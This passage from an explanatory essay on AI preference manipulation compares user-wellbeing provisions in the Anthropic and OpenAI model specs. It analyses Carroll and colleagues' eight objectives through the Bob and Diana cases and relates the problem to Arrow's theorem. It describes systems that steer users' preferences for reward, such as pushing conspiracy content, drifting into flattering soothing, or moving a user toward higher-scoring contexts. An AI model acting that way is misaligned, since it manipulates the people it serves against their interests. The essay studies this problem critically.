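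Alice's two requests have the same rank because both come from a user. OpenAI's general rule for messages of equal rank is that a later one replaces an earlier one, which favours her current self and would get her the burger. The rule is sensible for most conversations, where people correct themselves or move on to something else. It is least suitable for instructions meant to bind the person later, and a model would have to recognise that Alice's earlier request was one.

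But OpenAI limits what the current user can decide. It has committed to optimising for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* adds that models should help people make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. Since October 2025, the rules that nobody can override have included a section, "Respect real-world ties", which discourages behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. It applies even to users who think of the assistant as a companion. OpenAI updated the Model Spec again in August 2026, partly to clarify which relationships with an assistant are appropriate for teenagers.

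| Provision | Closest objective | What somebody still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: respect users' decisions about their own lives | myopic | When a decision reflects a passing state |
| Anthropic: accept reliance that a person would endorse on reflection | privileged | What they would conclude, and after what kind of reflection |
| Anthropic: people should leave feeling better off | final | Whether the conversation produced the feeling in an acceptable way |
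| OpenAI: a user's later message replaces an earlier one | myopic | Whether the earlier one was meant to bind them |
| OpenAI: optimise for benefit, not unhelpful time on the site | privileged | Who decides what is beneficial |
| OpenAI: avoid steering users with an agenda | constrained real-time | Which influence counts as steering |
| OpenAI: avoid encouraging isolation and emotional reliance | constrained real-time | How much reliance is too much |

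The matches are loose, especially in the last two rows, since OpenAI discourages only particular kinds of influence and not all of it.

The two companies differ most clearly on how an assistant should treat someone who has come to prefer its company to other people's. Askell and colleagues want Claude to provide emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. They generally judge reliance by whether the person would endorse it on reflection, so it could be acceptable for a housebound user who has thought carefully about it. OpenAI's restriction doesn't depend on the user's endorsement. This protects people whose endorsement results from months with the assistant, but it may also lead a model to discourage the housebound user from something that is good for them.

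Both companies warn against flattery and want users to benefit in the long run, so an assistant that deliberately soothed Alice until she stopped caring about her health would conflict with either policy. An assistant that did so by accident would be harder to detect. A good friend would usually offer a kind word after a bad day, and a reward model that compares each reply with the policy would probably give it a high score every time. The harm comes from the combined effect of hundreds of such replies, which training that scores one reply at a time doesn't measure.

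## Why no single choice suits every domain

Anthropic and OpenAI each combine several objectives in one policy, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single objective would be enough, because each of the eight they compare goes wrong in at least one case. They also describe two people whose situations are mathematically identical but seem to call for opposite treatment.

### Eight objectives compared

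Those two people are Bob and Diana. Diana is lying on the couch, tired, scrolling through bad news on her phone. Her AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or leave her alone. If it nudges her, she is energised at the next step, and otherwise she is tired. When she is tired, she doesn't want nudges. Once energised, she wants them even for times when she will be tired, though she knows she won't want them then.

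The table shows what an optimal system does under each objective over a multi-step interaction. Carroll and colleagues judge each behaviour desirable (✓), roughly acceptable (~✓), undesirable (✗) or hard to assess (?).

| Objective | Bob | Diana | Derek, the would-be poet | Clickbait reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | show content ✗ | nudge ? | leave alone ✓ | news, then clickbait at the last step ✓ |
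| Final | show content ✗ | nudge ? | encourage until the last step ✗ | news ✓ |
| Initial | starts natural: leave alone ✓; starts influenced: show content ✗ | starts tired: leave alone ~✓; starts energised: nudge ? | encourage ✗ | clickbait ✗ |
| Natural shifts | leave alone ✓ | leave alone ~✓ | encourage ✗ | clickbait ✗ |
| Constrained real-time | leave alone ✓ | leave alone ~✓ | leave alone ✓ | news ✓ |
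| Myopic | while natural: leave alone ✓; while influenced: show content ✗ | while tired: leave alone ~✓; while energised: nudge ? | encourage ✗ | while trusting: clickbait ✗; while disillusioned: news ✓ |
| Privileged | natural self: leave alone ✓; influenced self: show content ✗ | tired self: leave alone ~✓; energised self: nudge ? | ambitious self: encourage ✗; unhappy self: leave alone ✓ | trusting self: clickbait ✗; disillusioned self: news ✓ |
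| ParetoUD | leave alone ✓ | leave alone ~✓ | leave alone ✓ | news ✓ |

These verdicts are value judgements, and Carroll and colleagues say that readers may object. Where several policies tie, they list the one that seems worst. This affects the myopic system's verdict in Derek's case. With the numbers used earlier, his poetry earns no reward until the next step, so the policies tie for a system that looks only one step ahead. For the constrained objective, they list news throughout, although the constraint strictly allows one clickbait item at the end.

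Six of the eight rows contain at least one ✗, and the failures are in different places. The real-time objective gives the right result for Derek and the wrong one for Bob, while the natural shifts objective does the reverse. A developer who tested a system on only one of these people could easily pick an objective that fails for the other.

The constrained real-time objective and ParetoUD have no ✗ in the table, but a switched-off system would get the same marks, because inaction is at least roughly acceptable in all four cases. The case against these two objectives therefore has to come from people whom a system ought to influence, such as the grateful cyclists and Taylor. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must choose between being too cautious and deciding for themselves which influence is acceptable.

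### The argument from identical structure

In every row, the system treats Bob and Diana in the same way, and only the verdicts differ. This is because Diana's numbers are exactly Bob's. When tired, she gives +10 to being left alone and −100 to a nudge. When energised, she gives −100 and +100. We can turn any record of Bob's interaction into one of Diana's by replacing "natural" with "tired", "influenced" with "energised" and "show content" with "nudge". Call this translation $f$. A rule depends only on structure if it gives translated trajectories the same utility:

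$$U_{\text{Diana}}(f(\xi)) = U_{\text{Bob}}(\xi) \quad \text{for every trajectory } \xi$$

The real-time objective, for example, gives three nudges a total of +100 and three quiet steps +30, as it did for Bob. The translation also matches inaction with inaction, so the argument covers rules that use the inaction policy as a baseline. Set out in full, it runs as follows:

1. Bob's case and Diana's have the same structure.
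2. The right actions differ. The system should nudge Diana and leave Bob alone.
3. A rule that depends only on structure recommends corresponding actions in both cases.
4. Any such rule is therefore wrong about Bob or about Diana.

The third step follows from the definition, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to deny either that the right actions differ or that the structures match.

### Should the system nudge Diana?

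When Diana is tired, she doesn't want nudges, and perhaps her trainer should respect that. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that nudging her may be paternalistic. They mark the case as hard to assess, and assume only for the sake of argument that nudging is right. If the system should leave both people alone, ParetoUD and several other objectives handle both cases correctly.

But this reply must also work for every other case with the same structure. A man with severe depression might want his app to stop suggesting that he call his doctor on his worst days, but on better days want it to keep suggesting this, especially on the worst ones. If a suggestion usually leads to a better day and silence to another bad one, and his scores are the same as Bob's, the argument applies just as well to him as to Diana. Far more people would want the app to speak up in his case than in hers, but to escape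 the argument we would have to say that the app should leave him alone too.

### Facts that the model leaves out

A better objection is that the two cases match only because the model leaves out important facts. The conspiracy theories are false, whereas exercise is good for Diana. She presumably installed the trainer to make herself exercise, and she can delete it. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on these omissions, but they think developers will rarely manage to collect all the relevant facts and express them as scores.

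How the facts enter the model also matters. If a developer labels Bob's videos "false" and Diana's workouts "healthy" but leaves all the scores and transitions unchanged, every system behaves as before, because none of the eight objectives uses such labels. The labels make a difference only if they change somebody's scores or the utility function refers to them directly.

A developer could change the scores by adding another self to each model, such as Bob a month after he recovers and Diana after a month of training. Recovered Bob would probably side with natural Bob, and fitter Diana with energised Diana. The two cases would then differ in structure, and a rule that follows the majority of selves would get both right. But that result depends on which selves the developer chose to add. If they had instead added Bob after a month on a conspiracy forum, the majority would have sided against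 natural Bob.

A table of scores also shows that someone's preferences changed, but not why. Keswani and colleagues argue that alignment requires understanding the mechanism behind a change, because a system should follow legitimate changes but may be right to ignore illegitimate ones. If they are right, knowing exactly what each self wants is not enough to align a system.

### Would the real numbers differ?

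Bob and Diana probably wouldn't give the same scores. A notification from a fitness app is a small annoyance, and tired Diana might rate it at −5 rather than −100. More accurate scores could distinguish the two cases without any facts about exercise or conspiracy theories.

For some objectives this makes no difference. Tired Diana still prefers +10 to −5, so a system that follows her initial preferences still leaves her alone, and she still vetoes the nudge under ParetoUD. The objection helps the real-time objective most, because that objective already nudges Diana and only needs to stop influencing Bob. If influenced Bob's true score for conspiracy content were +10 instead of +100, constant influence would total

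$$-100 + 10(H-1) = 10H - 110$$

which is always less than the $10H$ for leaving him alone. The real-time objective would then be right about both people.

This defence relies on comparing scores between selves. In these examples, each self gives one score to each of two actions. Without a common scale, we can learn only which action each self prefers, and Bob's selves have the same preferences as Diana's. Carroll and colleagues also think it quite plausible that developers would in practice learn the same or very similar scores for both people. Learned scores are somewhat inaccurate anyway, because people give feedback imperfectly.

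### Utility functions that mention conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues also imagine a system that starts at random with either Bob or Diana, and write that any choice of $U(\xi)$ will get one of them wrong. Taken literally, this is too strong. If the system can't tell which of them it is dealing with, it has to treat them alike. But if the trajectory records who the person is and what the AI showed them, a utility function can use that information:

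$$U(\xi) = \begin{cases} \sum_t R_{\text{energised}}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) & \text{if the AI is a fitness trainer} \\ \sum_t R_{\text{natural}}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) & \text{if it offers conspiracy content} \end{cases}$$

A system with this function nudges Diana and leaves Bob alone. The function is a function of trajectories, so the theorem about reducing a DR-MDP to an ordinary decision problem applies to it.

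The argument therefore rules out general formulas that use only scores, transitions and a baseline, but not every utility function. Carroll and colleagues say that designers can easily write special functions for simple cases like these. The function above works because somebody decided in advance that exercise is worth encouraging and conspiracy theories are not.

A real product requires many such decisions. Carroll and colleagues give the example of social media, where almost any choice of content influences people. A designer would have to decide whether the system may steer users towards particular hobbies, travel destinations or political parties, and what to do about the thousands of cases that nobody listed. The designer could train a model on people's judgements of many such cases and use it to judge new ones. That would save work, but the system would follow the values of whoever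 supplied the judgements.

### How this differs from Arrow's theorem

"No rule gets every case right" sounds like an impossibility theorem. The most famous one is by the economist Kenneth Arrow, who asked in 1951 how to combine several people's rankings of some options into one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), he proved that with more than two options, no procedure meets all of these conditions:

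- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties.
- If everybody strictly prefers one option to another, the combined ranking does too.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences always prevail.
- The combined ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

We can apply Arrow's theorem to one person by treating their selves as the voters and the AI's policies as the options. The initial and privileged objectives make one self a dictator. Weighted averages use the strength of preferences, which Arrow left out because he thought it made no sense to compare strengths between people. The real-time objective also uses strengths, and it violates the unanimity condition, because in the earlier example the system influenced the person even though both selves wanted it to do nothing.

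ParetoUD does not rank every policy. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) describes a similar approach, relying only on comparisons where everyone agrees, as a common way around Arrow's result. Voting theory has identified the drawback. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a procedure that meets Arrow's other conditions but is allowed some inconsistency about ties gives every member of some group a veto, and ParetoUD gives every reachable self a similar veto.

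*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a similar theorem holds for procedures that only choose a winner. This is the relevant case for an AI, which has to pick one policy but doesn't need a full ranking.

Arrow's theorem covers every possible procedure, but the comparison of objectives covers only eight, so somebody may yet propose a better one. Carroll and colleagues say only that a straightforward solution may not exist. The argument about Bob and Diana covers every rule that depends only on structure, but it rests on a value judgement and fails for anyone who would leave Diana alone. Arrow's conditions are also value judgements, as he said himself. More information helps with Bob and Diana, provided that the rule can use it, but knowing more about the voters' rankings doesn't help with Arrow's problem, because his conditions conflict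 whatever we know.

A closer parallel is the economist Amartya Sen's criticism of what he called welfarism, the view that we should judge outcomes only by how much utility people get from them. In Arrow's framework, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this means that rights, equality and people's motives for their preferences count only if the preferences themselves reflect them. Sen argued that this can be too restrictive even when everybody agrees. The eight objectives are welfarist in that they judge outcomes only by the preferences of one person's different selves, unless a designer chooses which self to privilege on other grounds. Kanwal and Tran object on much the same grounds that an AI can satisfy people's expressed preferences by shaping them.

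### Choosing by domain

One way to avoid Arrow's result is to drop the requirement that a procedure work for every combination of rankings. If everyone dividing a pie wants the biggest slice, the procedure doesn't have to handle someone who wants the smallest. Similarly, a developer can choose a separate rule for each kind of product instead of a general one.

An algebra tutor exists to change its students, so forbidding influence would defeat its purpose. Its developer could treat the judgement of people who have mastered algebra as a privileged standard, but only for how well the tutor teaches algebra. The tutor would then not be rewarded for changing a student's politics. A therapy chatbot could start from the client's stated goals, because the client has asked for those changes. It would need to review the goals with the client regularly, since otherwise it could hold the client to ideas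 they came to therapy to question. Most readers of a news feed have not asked to be changed, so its developer has more reason to limit influence, for example by comparing the feed with a chronological one.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give another reason to choose by domain. In a narrow setting such as buying groceries or planning a trip, people usually know how to trade off quality against cost, or time against comfort, so a single reward function can represent what they want. But it represents only their judgement of how well the system does that task, so a reward function learned from grocery orders is unlikely to be a good guide to someone's health or career.

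Even a narrow domain can include very different cases. A history tutor may have to teach students about conspiracy theories, and one news feed can encourage a reader both to take up hiking and to switch political parties.

### A general assistant has to recognise the domain

Alice's assistant does her shopping, answers her questions about health and listens after a bad day. It could use a different reward function in each of these contexts, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out a problem. If $c_t$ is the context at step $t$, the system still maximises one sum:

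$$U(\xi) = \sum_t R(s_t, c_t)$$

Suppose the assistant can earn 10 points a step for shopping, but only 3 for helping Alice with her health, because progress is slow. It then scores higher by steering her from talking about her health to ordering things. The real-time objective gave the system the same incentive to influence Bob, except that here the system is choosing between contexts instead of selves.

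Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving the system incomplete preferences. It would rank trajectories that pass through the same contexts at the same times, but have no preference between trajectories whose contexts differ. It would try to do each task well and have no reason to keep Alice on one of them. No single $U(\xi)$ can express this, because it assigns every trajectory a number, and any two numbers can be compared. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it is still unclear how to build such preferences into a system at scale.

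The assistant also has to work out which context it is in. When Alice asks for a burger after a bad day, her request involves shopping, health and comfort at once. She could choose the assistant's mode from a menu, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention, but few people would do that before such a routine request.

What is appropriate depends on the situation, on people's roles and on their culture. People usually recognise it without effort, but it is hardest to judge in unfamiliar settings where a lot is at stake. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) uses Peter Railton's example of a traveller stranded in Dallas who readily phones an old friend there. In Tokyo she would hesitate to call a former exchange student, because she wouldn't know how he might take it. What is appropriate can also depend on someone's state of mind, since it may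 be wrong to raise a difficult subject with a person who is sad or frightened. An assistant that changes how a user feels may therefore also change which rule it should follow.

Uncertainty about the domain brings back a problem that choosing by domain seemed to avoid. Suppose an assistant can recommend videos that might get a user exercising or might draw him into medical conspiracy theories. Let $p$ be the probability that his case is like Diana's. If it is, his energised self judges, and each step of influence is worth 200 points more than inaction (+100 instead of −100). If his case is like Bob's, his natural self judges, and each step of influence costs 110 points. A system that maximises the expected score recommends the videos when

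$$200p > 110(1-p)$$

or when $p$ is above about 0.35. It would recommend them even if they were more likely to make him a conspiracy theorist than to get him exercising. As with the weights on Bob's selves, the threshold depends on the scale of each self's scores. The developer has already decided which self should judge in each domain, but still has to compare the scores of different selves when the system isn't sure which domain it is in.

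A developer could instead require near certainty before the system influences anyone, but this would leave many people like Diana on the couch. Often the assistant can ask people what they want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good assistant avoids carrying a person's preferences from one context to another without good reason. It could ask this user what he hopes to get from the videos before recommending any, while they have not yet influenced his answer.
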